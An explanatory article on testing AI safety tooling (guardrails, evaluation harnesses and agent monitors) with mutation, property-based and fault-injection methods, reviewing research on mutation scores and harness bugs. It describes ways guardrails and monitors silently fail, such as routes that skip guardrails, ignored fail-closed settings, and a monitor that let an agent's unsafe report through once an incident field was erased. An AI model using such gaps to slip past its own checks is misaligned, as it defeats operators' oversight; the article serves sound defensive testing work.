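# Testing AI safety tools with mutation and property-based methods

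## The tools under test and the ways of testing them

Developers usually surround a language model with software that blocks harmful requests, measures what the model can do, or watches what it does once it has access to email, files or a company's servers. This software is called safety tooling, and like all software it has bugs. Many are hard to notice because the rest of the system keeps working. An assistant still answers normally if its filter never runs, and a scoring program that drops a tenth of its questions still prints a percentage. Two of the main methods software engineers use to find such bugs are mutation testing, which plants small errors in a program to see whether its tests catch them, and property-based testing, which searches generated inputs for one that breaks a stated rule.

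### Guardrails, evaluation harnesses and monitors

A guardrail is a check on a model's inputs, outputs or tool calls (its requests to run outside functions, such as a database query) that can block or alter them. LiteLLM, for example, is an open-source gateway that passes requests from applications to many companies' models and can attach guardrails to them. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* documentation page lists the points at which a guardrail can run: before the call to the model, alongside it, or after it. A logging-only mode scans the traffic afterwards and records each verdict, including those that would have blocked a request, without blocking anything. A guardrail behaves correctly if it runs whenever its configuration calls for it and then acts on its verdict, which means stopping the request in a blocking mode and recording the verdict in logging-only mode.

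An evaluation harness is software that runs a model on tasks, scores the results and reports them. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the harness, which carries out the measurement, from the benchmark, which supplies the tasks, reference answers and metrics. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source example. Its evaluations combine a dataset of questions and target answers, solvers that put the questions to the model, and scorers that grade its responses.

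A harness behaves correctly if it follows its documented scoring rules. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* works through a run of four samples. The model gets one right and one wrong. On the third, the scoring code crashes, and on the fourth, a second model acting as grader returns a verdict that Inspect cannot read. If the run continues past the crash, Inspect leaves the last two samples out of the denominator and reports an accuracy of 1/2. If the third sample had instead crashed while the model was still working, and the user had switched on a setting that scores partial work, a wrong partial answer would count and the accuracy would be 1/3. Both figures are correct under the documented rules. A harness that reported 1/2 in the second case would be faulty, but the figure alone would not reveal the error.

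A monitor watches a running system and flags violations of a specification. The specification can be simple. In the tutorial for the monitoring library Reelay, for example, a system must issue a warning if a door has been open for at least five minutes. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a Python package with public code that connects monitors such as Reelay's to AI agents. The paper defines a monitor as a state machine that, on each observation σ, moves from state q to a new state q′ = δ(q, σ) and returns a verdict λ(q′) or no verdict. Its running example is an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent's specification permits a repair only if an approval occurred within the last six steps and a checkpoint was saved within the last three, and it forbids reports that contain a secret. A monitor for this agent behaves correctly if it raises the alarms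 that the specification requires and no others. AgenticRV can also hold an operation until the verdict arrives, which lets a monitor serve as a guardrail.

### Judging well and running properly

Many guardrails rely on a classifier, often itself a model, to decide whether a piece of text is acceptable. Developers can test how well the classifier judges content and, separately, whether the surrounding software runs the classifier, passes on its judgement and records it. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), which introduced NVIDIA's guardrail library, urges developers to test guardrails thoroughly before production and offers tools to measure their performance, which mostly concerns how well the classifier judges content. Fuzzers that try to get disallowed text past a filter also test the classifier's judgement. Mutation testing, property-based testing and related methods can check the surrounding software.

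Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction for harnesses, treating the validity of a benchmark and the operational reliability of the software that runs it as independent engineering problems. The same independence holds for guardrails, which can fail because the gateway never sends a request to the classifier, however accurate the classifier is, or because the classifier returns a wrong verdict that the gateway correctly delivers.

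### The test oracle problem

A test runs a program on some input and uses a rule, called the test oracle, to decide whether the result is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates this with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns false. To judge that result, the tester has to know that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. The test oracle problem is that, for most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

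*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, sorts responses to the oracle problem into four groups. Testers can take the oracle from a formal specification, derive it from other material such as an earlier version of the program, or rely on an implicit oracle, which catches only obvious faults such as crashes. If none of these is possible, they can ask a person. The survey also defines an oracle as sound if everything it accepts is correct, so an unsound oracle passes faulty software. An oracle is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, and an incomplete one raises false alarms about good software. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete.

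The oracle problem is easier for guardrails if testers separate whether a message is harmful, which may be a matter of opinion, from whether the gateway blocks a message after its classifier has returned "block". The second question has a definite answer, which a tester can check by swapping the classifier for a stand-in that always returns "block". LiteLLM similarly lets developers replace the model's output with a mock response, so they can test guardrails without calling a model. The problem is harder for harnesses because their output is usually an average. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a fault can then appear as a small shift in a score, where ordinary software would fail a test outright. Nobody knows a new model's true score, so a fault that lowers the reported score by two points looks the same as a slightly weaker model.

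Oracles are also code and can have bugs. *TinyMonOS* (2026), which describes an operating system and compiler written by an AI, reports 12 defects in the project's oracles. In one case the test runner had no expected exit code for a test and silently skipped it. The AI agent found two others by reading the output, where a success line directly followed an error line. The paper describes a false pass as the most dangerous output of an oracle, because the agent trusts it and moves on.

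### Mutation testing and line coverage

Mutation testing evaluates a program's tests rather than the program itself. It requires a program, a test suite and a list of small changes, such as replacing one comparison with another. A mutation tool applies each change to a separate copy of the program, called a mutant. A mutant is killed if its change alters any test result and survives otherwise. The tool reports the surviving mutants, which contain changes the tests failed to detect, and a mutation score, which is the share of killable mutants that the suite killed. How well the score predicts the suite's ability to detect real bugs depends on how closely the changes resemble those bugs.

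A small example comes from muttest's *What is Mutation Testing and Why Does it Matter?*, part of the documentation of a mutation-testing package for the R language. The function under test, `above_threshold`, returns `x > threshold`. Its test passes in the values 1, 5 and 10 with a threshold of 3, and checks that the result consists of true/false values and has length three. Every line of the function runs, so line coverage, the share of lines that run during the tests, is 100%. Yet the test passes on every one of these mutants:

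| Comparison | Result for 1, 5, 10 | Result for 3 |
|---|---|---|
| `>` (original) | false, true, true | false |
| `>=` | false, true, true | true |
| `<` | true, false, false | false |
| `==` | false, false, false | true |

The test checks only that the code returns three true/false values, and all four versions do. Line coverage records that the code ran, and the surviving mutants show that the test would detect none of these faults.

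Checking the three values themselves would kill `<` and `==` but leave `>=` alive, because none of the inputs equals the threshold. A boundary test asserting that `above_threshold(3, 3)` returns false would kill it, because the mutant returns true. muttest shows the same pattern on a function that checks whether an age is at least 18. Tests with ages 25 and 10 kill one of two mutants, for a score of 50%, and adding a test with age 18 brings the score to 100%. Some mutants can't be killed by any test. If the threshold were always 3.5 and the inputs always whole numbers, `>` and `>=` would always give the same result. Testers call such a mutant equivalent and leave it out of the score.

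The boundary test also raises the oracle problem again. The documentation's code includes a comment questioning whether `>` should have been `>=`. If so, the correct boundary test expects true, the original program fails it, and the "mutant" is the correct version. Someone who knows what the function is for has to decide, because the mutation tool cannot. The same choice arises in guardrails. One sample configuration for LiteLLM sets 0.8 as the minimum confidence for keeping a detected credit card number, and `>` and `>=` give different results for a detection that scores exactly 0.8.

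### Generated inputs, comparisons and deliberate faults

Property-based testing checks a property, which is a rule that must hold for every valid input. A generator produces the inputs, and the test returns a counterexample if it finds one. *Property-Based Testing in Practice*, by Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, gives the example of a binary search tree, a data structure that keeps its entries in order. Inserting a number into a valid tree must always give a valid tree. The testing library tries hundreds or thousands of random trees and numbers, and when a case breaks the rule, a component called a shrinker reduces it to a simpler case that still fails. Most random trees are not valid search trees, so most of what a naive generator produces is unusable. For the threshold function, a suitable property is that no number is above itself, which kills the `>=` mutant at any threshold.

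Fuzzing needs only a program and a supply of generated inputs or settings, many of them malformed. It returns the inputs that made the program crash or otherwise fail. Goldstein and colleagues note that fuzzing and property-based testing share much of their technical basis, but that engineers typically use fuzzing on complete systems to find crashes and memory errors, and property-based testing on smaller modules to find logic errors. A fuzzer with only an implicit oracle will not flag a guardrail that lets every message through without crashing.

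A metamorphic relation is a rule that links the outputs for related inputs, useful when the correct output is unknown. The tester needs a way to produce related inputs, and the test returns a set of them that breaks the rule. In Mughal and Bilal's simple case, running the leap-year function twice on the same year should give the same result. A stronger relation is that two years 400 apart must get the same answer, which a tester can check without knowing which years are leap years. For a guardrail that covers both streamed and ordinary responses, one relation would be that the same text gets the same verdict either way, provided the classifier is deterministic.

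Differential testing compares two systems that should agree and reports the inputs on which they differ. Ferrando compared the Reelay monitor for the incident-response agent with a separately written evaluator of the same specification. The two gave the same verdict at every step of all 1,554 sequences of one to four events drawn from six kinds, a total of 5,910 comparisons. A mutant that changed the limit on an approval's age from six steps to seven would have survived all of these comparisons, because a four-step history is too short to contain an approval more than six steps old. Ferrando therefore also tested 35 combinations of approval and checkpoint ages on both sides of the limits, which would kill that mutant, and the monitor permitted repairs exactly where it should.

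Two monitoring engines could also agree on a wrong verdict if both received the same wrongly grouped events. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, checked their monitor against MonPoly, an independent engine, and the two agreed at every time point. But they also describe a fault that occurs before events reach any engine. A single tool call can make several facts true at once, and software that passes these facts to the monitor one after another, instead of together, distorts every time window in the specification without raising an error.

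Fault injection means breaking a component on purpose to check whether the tests or monitors detect it. The tester needs a component they can break and an expectation of what should happen next. Ferrando ran a similar experiment in which an agent made eight requests to send reports, six of them unsafe. With full information, the monitors blocked all six and allowed the two safe ones. When Ferrando erased the field that identifies the incident, an approval for one incident also covered a report about another, and an unsafe report was sent. When the approval monitor received events from only one of the two software layers, the evidence of approval was lost and both safe reports were blocked. In general, if two histories τ and τ′ look the same to the monitor, the specification must give the same answer for both, or obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⇒ b(τ) = b(τ′). Without the incident field, no monitor can tell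 whether an approval and a report concern the same incident.

Faults may also depend on a combination of settings. In t-way testing, the tests together cover every combination of values for any t settings. A guardrail with four modes, three options for streaming and an on/off default has 24 configurations, but 12 tests are enough to cover every pair of values.

### Fail-open, fail-closed and silent failure

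If a check cannot reach a decision, for instance because the service that runs its classifier is down, it can fail open and let the action proceed, or fail closed and refuse it. LiteLLM's integrations differ in their defaults. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes a guardrail that fails open, with the gateway logging that it failed to respond. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes one that fails closed and returns an error, with fail-open as an option. Either default can be reasonable, since failing closed turns an outage of the guardrail into an outage of the service. A tester has to know which behaviour the operator intended to tell whether a request that goes through during an outage is a bug.

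The evaluation harness Inspect offers users a similar choice. By default, it stops an evaluation at the first sample that produces an error, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors*. Users can instead set it to tolerate some share of errors, such as 10%, in which case it leaves the failed samples unscored and displays a warning.

A silent failure is a fault that yields a plausible result and no error. Failing open with a log entry is not quite silent, although the effect is much the same if nobody reads the log. Fiddler, a company whose guardrails plug into the LiteLLM gateway, gives a clearer example. It warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept a setting that governs what happens on an error but then ignore it, so an operator could set it, see no warning and believe it was in force. API7, which makes another gateway, documents routes on which guardrails never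 run. A fail-closed setting makes no difference there because it takes effect only when a check runs and fails, and the usage records for those routes do not show that the check was skipped.

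## What a mutation score can and cannot prove

If a tool makes M mutants, E of them equivalent, and the tests kill K, the formula for the mutation score is

score = K / (M − E)

Suppose a tool makes 100 mutants of a guardrail gateway, 10 are equivalent to the original, and the tests kill 72. The score is 72/90, or 80%. The tester can count the total and killed mutants, but the number of equivalent mutants is usually an estimate, because no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike. A tester who overlooks all 10 equivalent mutants reports 72/100, or 72%. A tester who removes those 10 and also mistakes 10 killable survivors for equivalent mutants reports 72/80, or 90%.

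Equivalent mutants occur even in tiny programs. In the course notes *Lecture 2*, a function returns the smaller of two numbers, and changing its `<` to `<=` never changes the result. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent. If nobody removes them, a suite that kills every killable mutant scores 95% on a program where 5% of mutants are equivalent and 80% on one where 20% are, so uncorrected scores for different programs are not comparable. Two suites run on the same mutants of the same program still rank in the right order, because the equivalent mutants lower both scores by the same factor.

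### The coupling effect

Even a perfect score directly shows only that the tests catch a list of tiny changes to the code. In 1978, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward set out two assumptions that connect such changes to real bugs. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so a real bug is usually a small departure from the right code. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests which catch simple faults also catch complex ones.

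The coupling effect is plausible but can fail. For example, a guardrail might remove credit card numbers when its detector's confidence is at least 0.8. A test with a confidence of exactly 0.8 kills the mutant that changes `>=` to `>`, and it would probably also catch a faulty rewrite of the comparison. It would not catch a rewrite that checks only the first card number in each message. How often real bugs resemble each of these faulty rewrites is an empirical question.

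### Mutants and real bugs

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each bug, they built pairs of test suites that differed by a single new or strengthened test. The suite with that test caught the bug, and the other missed it. They then ran both suites on mutants of the repaired code, about 230,000 in total. For 73% of the bugs, the test that exposed the bug also killed a mutant that the weaker suite had missed.

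When the decisive test ran new lines of code, it killed 28 additional mutants on average. When it ran no new lines, it killed only two on average, and in 40% of these cases it killed none. A suite can therefore gain the ability to catch a serious bug while its score barely changes.

Just and colleagues also reviewed the 95 bugs that had no matching mutant. Better mutation rules, such as swapping two arguments of the same type, would have helped with 32 of them. For the other 63, or about 17% of all the bugs, they saw no suitable rule. More than half of these were wrong algorithms. In another of the 63, the code read data directly instead of calling a helper function that first checks whether the data exists. Other tests already killed every mutant of the helper, so the test that exposed the bug added nothing to the score.

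In a second experiment, Just and colleagues generated 35,141 test suites with three tools and compared suites that caught a bug with suites that missed it. They counted only mutants in code that both suites ran, so differences in coverage could not explain the result. The suites that caught the bug had significantly higher mutation scores for 182 of 194 bugs. They concluded that researchers can use mutants in place of real faults when comparing test suites.

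However, they had not controlled for the number of tests. Larger suites tend to kill more mutants and find more bugs, so the two could correlate even if the score itself carried little information. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, checked this with 231 of the same Java bugs and 68 bugs in four C programs. For each bug, they drew 10,000 random suites of varying sizes from a large pool of tests, then 10,000 at each of several fixed sizes. Most correlations between mutation score and bug detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when size varied, but fell to roughly 0.05–0.20 when size was fixed.

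Papadakis and colleagues traced the weak correlations to irrelevant mutants. For half of the bugs, at least one mutant behaved almost exactly like the bug, in that nearly the same tests caught both. But only about 1% of all mutants even moderately resembled the bug under study. Every mutant counts equally toward the score, so the few informative ones barely affect it.

Still, among suites of equal size, the 10% with the highest mutation scores were better at catching bugs than randomly chosen suites. Where the gain was statistically significant, it averaged 11 percentage points for the Java bugs and 46 for the C bugs. There was no significant gain for 93 of the 231 Java bugs and 9 of the 68 C bugs.

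Papadakis and colleagues reproduced the raw correlation that Just and colleagues found, but the two studies interpret it differently. Just and colleagues attribute it to the mutants, while Papadakis and colleagues attribute most of it to suite size and warn against using mutants as substitutes for real faults in experiments. The later study's interpretation is more convincing because it controlled for suite size. Its criticism applies much less to the finding that 73% of bugs have a matching mutant, because that finding came from suites that differed by only one test. The dispute also matters less to a developer who wants to improve a test suite, because writing tests to kill surviving mutants makes the suite both larger and more discriminating.

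Earlier research was also divided. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants resemble real faults, and that hand-planted faults seem harder to detect than real ones. Six years later, Akbar Siami Namin and Sahitya Kakarla studied the same C program and the same 38 real faults, and found only a weak correlation.

### Programs that behave randomly

For an ordinary program, running each test once is enough to decide whether a mutant is dead. Just and colleagues removed generated tests whose results varied, and accepted a suite once it had passed five times in a row. Testers can't remove the variation this way with an agent built on a language model, because it comes from the agent itself.

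If an agent passes a test 90% of the time, an equivalent mutant does too, but a single run of each will give different results in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). With ten such tests, assuming independent runs, an equivalent mutant has an 86% chance of differing from the original on at least one, in which case the tester would count it as killed under the ordinary rule.

One remedy is to run each test several times and take a majority vote. With five runs, an agent that passes 90% of the time passes the vote 99% of the time, so false kills become rare. But the vote also hides real deterioration. A mutant that passes only 60% of the time still passes 68% of five-run votes, and that share rises with more runs. If the test checks whether an agent refuses to send a secret, a majority vote could treat an agent that leaks the secret in four runs out of ten the same as one that leaks it in one out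 of ten.

A statistical test compares the two pass rates directly. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives a standard formula for the number of runs n that each version needs:

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the original and mutant pass rates, α is the accepted rate of false alarms, β is the accepted rate of misses, and the z values come from the normal distribution. With α = 5% and β = 10%, detecting a drop from 90% to 60% takes 32 runs of each version, and detecting a drop from 90% to 80% takes 215. At 215 runs per scenario, testing 100 mutants on ten scenarios would require 215,000 runs of the mutants alone.

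Running many comparisons also increases the number of false kills. If a mutant counts as killed when any of ten scenarios shows a difference at the 5% level, an equivalent mutant has about a 40% chance of being counted as killed. Testers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence in each scenario, but that takes still more runs.

Tests written by a language model can also introduce randomness. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, asked the same model several times to write tests for one Python program. The suites killed 69, 168, 50, 62 and 65 mutants. Comparing one suite from each of two models would therefore be weak evidence of which model writes better tests. In a second experiment, Otterson generated one initial suite, froze it, and had different models try to improve it, so that no model could benefit from a lucky first draft.

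Repeating a measurement does not remove a systematic error. In an earlier analysis by Otterson, an output limit silently cut off the more verbose model's replies. This caused almost all of the apparent large advantage (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶) of using a second company's model.

### AgentAssay

AgentAssay is an open-source Python library that applies these statistical ideas to agents. It mutates an agent's configuration instead of the agent's source code. Its twelve kinds of mutation fall into four classes: changes to the prompt (such as deleting an instruction), the tools (such as removing one), the underlying model (such as substituting an older version), and the context (such as cutting off part of the input).

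A test suite kills a mutant if, in at least one scenario, the overall verdict changes, the pass rate changes significantly and by more than a set minimum, or the distribution of outputs or behaviour shifts significantly. The verdict is "pass" if the whole confidence interval for the pass rate lies at or above the required threshold, "fail" if the whole interval lies below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Counting a changed verdict as a kill can therefore produce false kills, since an equivalent mutant near the boundary might move from "pass" to "inconclusive" by chance.

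The agent mutation score uses the usual formula with this new definition of a kill. A mutant is equivalent if its outputs have the same probability distribution as the original's for every input. Since nobody can check that, Bhardwaj proposes presuming a mutant equivalent if it shows no significant difference in a set number of trials. But surviving mutants also show no significant difference in trials. If a tester used the same scenarios, trials and thresholds for both decisions, every survivor would drop out of the denominator, and any suite that killed at least one mutant would score 100%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the rule can inflate scores. Avoiding this requires a separate, more sensitive check for equivalence, which means more testing.

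Bhardwaj also offers a mutation adequacy theorem, which aims to turn the score into a guarantee about real regressions, meaning changes that make an agent worse. If a suite's mutation score is at least τ, then for a regression with behavioural impact of at least δ,

P(the suite detects the regression) ≥ τ × (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀))

The scale parameter δ₀ represents the average impact of one mutation. With a score of 0.8, the guaranteed chance of detection is 51% for a regression as large as an average mutation and 76% for one three times as large. It approaches 80% for very large regressions. The proof has four steps:

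1. Any regression is approximately a chain of L mutations of the kinds in the library.
2. The suite misses each mutation in the chain with probability at most 1 − τ, and it misses the regression only if it misses them all.
3. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all of them is at most (1 − τ)^L.
4. The chain contains at least δ/δ₀ mutations, which leads to the exponential bound.

The proof's first two steps, which it assumes, already imply the conclusion. Every regression includes at least one mutation, which the suite catches with probability at least τ. By assumption, catching that mutation means catching the regression, so the suite catches the regression with probability at least τ. The theorem's bound is weaker because it multiplies τ by a number smaller than one. The independence assumption and the scale parameter aren't needed to reach that bound, and Bhardwaj reports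 no measured value for δ₀.

The theorem still relies on a very strong form of the coupling effect, which is DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward's assumption that tests for simple faults would also catch complex ones. Its proof also assumes that every regression is built from the library's own mutations. Bhardwaj's opening example, a provider silently updating a model, need not resemble any combination of them. Mutations can also offset each other. For example, a test that would catch the deletion of an instruction to refuse certain requests with the old model might miss it if the new model refuses those requests anyway.

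Step 2 also treats the share of mutants a suite kills as its chance of catching any given regression. A suite that kills all 80 of an agent's prompt mutants and none of its 20 tool mutants scores 80%, but its chance of catching a regression made up of those tool changes could be zero. The score would be a fair estimate only if real regressions were made up of mutants chosen at random. Bhardwaj notes that nobody has validated the coupling effect for agents at scale.

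The reported experiments do not fill this gap. They consist of 7,605 trials with five models and three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and code generation), and cost $227 in total. One batch of 750 trials was for "mutation analysis", but Bhardwaj reports no mutation score from it. Experiments that deliberately introduce regressions were still in preparation.

The main comparison is between ways of detecting changes in behaviour. The agents passed every test, so methods based on pass rates detected nothing. Another method summarises each run by features such as its length, cost and use of tools. The results table gives its detection rate as 86%, though the text also gives 79%. Because no change lowered the pass rate, these figures show how well the method detects differences in behaviour, which may be harmless, but not whether it finds faults.

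The experiments also included a sequential test, which reduces the number of runs by examining the results after each one and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. For agents that never failed, which are an easy case, it needed 22 runs on average, compared with 100 for a fixed design. For an agent that passes 90% of the time, Bhardwaj calculates an average of about 52 runs.

### Low and high scores for safety tools

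A low mutation score is good evidence that a test suite is weak, provided that the survivors are not equivalent mutants. This evidence doesn't depend on the coupling effect. If someone deletes the line that blocks a message and every test still passes, the tests would also miss the same deletion made by accident. The survivor shows that gap in the tests, however rare such accidents are.

The exact score means less, because it depends on which mutants were used. Kiele and colleagues gave language models programming problems with solutions and existing tests, and asked for faults that those tests would miss. On one benchmark, 87.7% of the resulting mutants passed the existing tests but failed a much larger set, which confirmed that they were real faults, compared with only 4.4% of mutants from a conventional rule-based tool. The same tests could therefore get a high score on the rule-based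 mutants and a very low one on the language models' mutants.

A high mutation score is evidence only about the classes of fault that the mutants represent. Some guardrail faults closely resemble the bypassed helper function that Just and colleagues found. A suite that calls a guardrail directly could kill every mutant of its code and still miss the API7 routes that skip guardrails. The Fiddler setting that older LiteLLM versions ignore is a similar fault. In such cases the fault is missing code, so a tool that mutates existing code has nothing to change there.

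The studies of real bugs may understate this problem because both mutated the repaired programs, which contained the missing code. Testers have to work with the unrepaired version. Papadakis and colleagues cite earlier work in which the choice of version made little difference overall, but that finding is not very reassuring when the fault is a missing call.

Testers can widen the range of faults by mutating settings as well as code, as some experimenters have done with agents' permissions and a policy engine's rules, or by designing mutants around a particular concern, as Meta does. They can also report a separate score for each class of mutant, which AgentAssay supports. The suite that killed 80 prompt mutants and missed 20 tool mutants would then score 100% for prompts and 0% for tools, so readers could see that its overall score of 80% does not mean broad protection.

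## Faults reported by users of evaluation harnesses

Mutants are most useful when they resemble faults that occur in practice. GitHub, a code-hosting site, has a large record of such faults in evaluation harnesses, because users of open-source projects file "issues" there to report bugs, request features or ask for help. Zhao and colleagues analysed the issues of 57 open-source harnesses. They know of no earlier research on harnesses as software products.

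### How the study classified issues

Of the 57 harnesses, 45 came from a community-maintained list of machine-learning tools and 12 from GitHub searches for phrases such as "evaluation library". Projects found by searching needed at least 500 stars (roughly, bookmarks by users) and some activity in the past year. The set includes Inspect and EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness (LM Eval), as well as tools for testing speech recognition and database search, so the results describe evaluation software in general, only some of which measures safety.

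By 6 January 2026, these projects had accumulated 19,638 issues. Zhao and colleagues kept the 16,560 that affected the running of evaluations. They gave each one a root cause and assigned it to one of five stages:

1. Provisioning: installing the harness and setting up access keys.
2. Specification: choosing the model, the questions, and the reference answers or judge.
3. Execution: running the model on the questions.
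4. Assessment: scoring each response and combining the scores.
5. Reporting: presenting the results, for example as charts or leaderboards.

A language model did most of the labelling. To calibrate it, two of the researchers first labelled a random sample of 377 issues independently. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

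Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, so κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The two researchers reached a κ of 0.894 when placing issues in the workflow but 0.758 on root causes, where they agreed 78% of the time. They then settled their disagreements and revised the instructions for the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, until its labels closely matched theirs. The final agreement was 94.2% on the workflow (κ = 0.931) and 89.3% on root causes (κ = 0.873).

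The model's higher scores don't mean it was better than the researchers at finding causes, because the researchers had worked independently, while the model had instructions tuned to match their agreed labels. Zhao and colleagues describe no separate batch of issues for a final check, so the model's error rate on new issues may be higher. Even at a disagreement rate of 10.7%, the researchers would reject about 1,770 root-cause labels, more than the roughly 1,370 issues labelled as algorithmic errors. Many of these mistakes may cancel out in the totals, but small differences between categories mean little.

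*AutoEmpirical* (2025) reports much lower accuracy on a similar task. The best language model it tested identified the root causes of only 49% of bugs, even with a predefined list of categories. This may be because the issue reports lacked detailed code and context. Zhao and colleagues gave their model each issue's comments, in which developers may explain the cause. Many of their issues were also feature requests, which are probably easier to recognise than the causes of bugs. The tuned instructions may also explain some of the gap.

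### What users reported

| Root cause | Share of issues | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | 24.3% | The harness lacks a function that users need |
| Poor documentation | 20.3% | Instructions are missing, incomplete or out of date |
| Missing validation | 17.2% | The harness accepts invalid inputs, outputs or states |
| Algorithmic error | 8.3% | The code runs but computes a wrong result |
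| Broken dependency | 7.6% | A change or outage in outside software breaks the harness |
| Configuration error | 7.0% | A setting is missing, has a bad default or doesn't take effect |
| Incompatible environment | 5.2% | The harness fails on some platforms or hardware |
| Architectural constraint | 3.3% | A needed change would require major redesign |
| Interface mismatch | 3.0% | Two components disagree about data types or formats |
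| Resource mishandling | 2.9% | The harness misuses memory, processors, files or connections |

The other 1.3% of issues fit none of the ten categories.

Nearly half of all issues concern missing features or documentation, which are not faults in existing code. Of the remaining issues, about 31% involve missing validation and 15% involve algorithmic errors. Missing validation can cause silent failures. The release notes for LM Eval 0.4.12 (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*) describe one example. Earlier versions let users switch on a model's reasoning mode for multiple-choice tasks, a combination that failed silently. The new version rejects it.

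The specification stage accounts for 41.4% of all issues, largely because that is where a harness connects to outside models and datasets. The assessment stage has fewer issues, but more of them affect whether scores are correct. Algorithmic errors make up 25.9% of the issues at that stage and missing validation 22.5%. Based on its share of all issues, the assessment stage has about 2,870 issues, including roughly 740 algorithmic errors and 650 cases of missing validation.

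Only five of the 57 harnesses (8.8%) can alert users to score regressions, by comparing a new result with earlier ones and checking whether the score has dropped below a threshold. If an update to the harness lowers the score of an unchanged model, an alert gives users a reason to look for a bug, but it would not help with bugs that were present from the first run or that raise scores. Margins of error, which 22.8% of the harnesses can calculate, would not reveal a wrong formula either, because they reflect chance variation.

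### Limits of the counts

Zhao and colleagues counted issues without weighting them by severity, so a confusing sentence in the documentation counts as much as a formula that corrupts every score. They also assigned each issue only one root cause and one stage. If a problem affected several stages, they assigned it to the earliest one it blocked, so some scoring problems may have been counted outside the assessment stage.

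Popular projects have more users to file issues, so they count for more in the totals. The study's ten full-stack platforms, which cover every stage from setup to reporting, average about 435 classified issues each, while its twelve single-metric libraries average 116. The difference may also arise because large platforms have more that can go wrong.

The percentages for particular types of harness are less certain because the paper's text and chart differ. For tools that test a single capability, such as writing correct code or resisting adversarial prompts, algorithmic errors make up 11.9% of issues in the text but 16.8% in the chart. The chart's counts add up to exactly the number of issues that received one of the ten labels, which suggests the chart is right. By either figure, this type of harness has the highest share of algorithmic errors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its specialised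 scoring methods have few other implementations to check against.

The comparison between stages is further biased because users who can't install a harness never get far enough to report a scoring fault. Scoring faults are also easier to overlook. An installation failure produces an error message that users can copy into an issue, but they report a wrong score only if they have a reason to doubt it. The 8.3% share for algorithmic errors is therefore not a reliable measure of how common they are.

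### Three silent scoring faults

One of the faults in the study concerns a metric in Hugging Face's Evaluate library for image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and true regions by the number in either. If TP is the number of correctly marked pixels, FP the number wrongly marked and FN the number missed, then

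IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

According to Zhao and colleagues, the metric left false positives out of the denominator and so computed recall. A model could therefore get a perfect score for an object by marking the whole image as that object. The results looked plausible, and the fault went unnoticed until a user checked them against a reference implementation.

However, the metric's source code from Hugging Face (2022) contains the correct formula. In its worked example, one label appears seven times in the predictions and four times in the reference, with three matches. The listed score is 3/(7 + 4 − 3) = 0.375, the correct IoU, whereas recall would be 3/4 = 0.75. Either the developers corrected an earlier formula, or the fault appears only with certain settings.

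The code allows the second possibility. Before calculating anything, it discards every pixel whose true label is one the user has chosen to ignore. Suppose an object covers 40 pixels of a 100-pixel image, and a model marks 60 pixels, 30 of them correctly. The IoU is 30/70, or 0.43. If the user has set the metric to ignore the background, the 30 wrongly marked pixels are dropped and the object's score becomes 30/40, or 0.75, which is its recall. The documentation's example doesn't show this problem because none of its wrong predictions fall on an ignored pixel. Whether this is a bug depends on what the user expects "ignore" to mean, since there are good reasons to leave out unlabelled pixels.

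The fault in LM Eval's version of LongBench, a benchmark for long documents, was easier to spot. Its summarisation tasks use ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. Good summaries can differ widely in wording, so scores are usually far below 1. A bug in the calculation caused LM Eval to report scores near 1.0 for the model LLaMA-3.1-8B on all these tasks. A user noticed the problem by comparing the output with published results.

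LM Eval's developers probably fixed the ROUGE-L fault in LongBench. The release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval* list two later changes to LongBench in version 0.4.9, one described as a bug fix and the other as a correction to its metric calculation, but neither description mentions ROUGE-L. *Merged, but Did It Fix the Issue?* (2026) found from 1,051 labelled issues that even a merged change that names an issue may not fix it. LongBench first appeared in version 0.4.9, so if either change fixed the fault, the fault never reached a numbered release and affected only people using the development version.

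The fault in LM Eval's version of BBQ is the most relevant to safety. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes when answering questions. Some questions give too little information to choose between two people, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. LM Eval's code assumed that the answers meaning "unknown" were always in the same positions in a list. When someone ran the task on a dataset with a different distribution of answers, the code misclassified more than 8,000 of them without raising an error. Such errors could make a model look more or less biased than it is.

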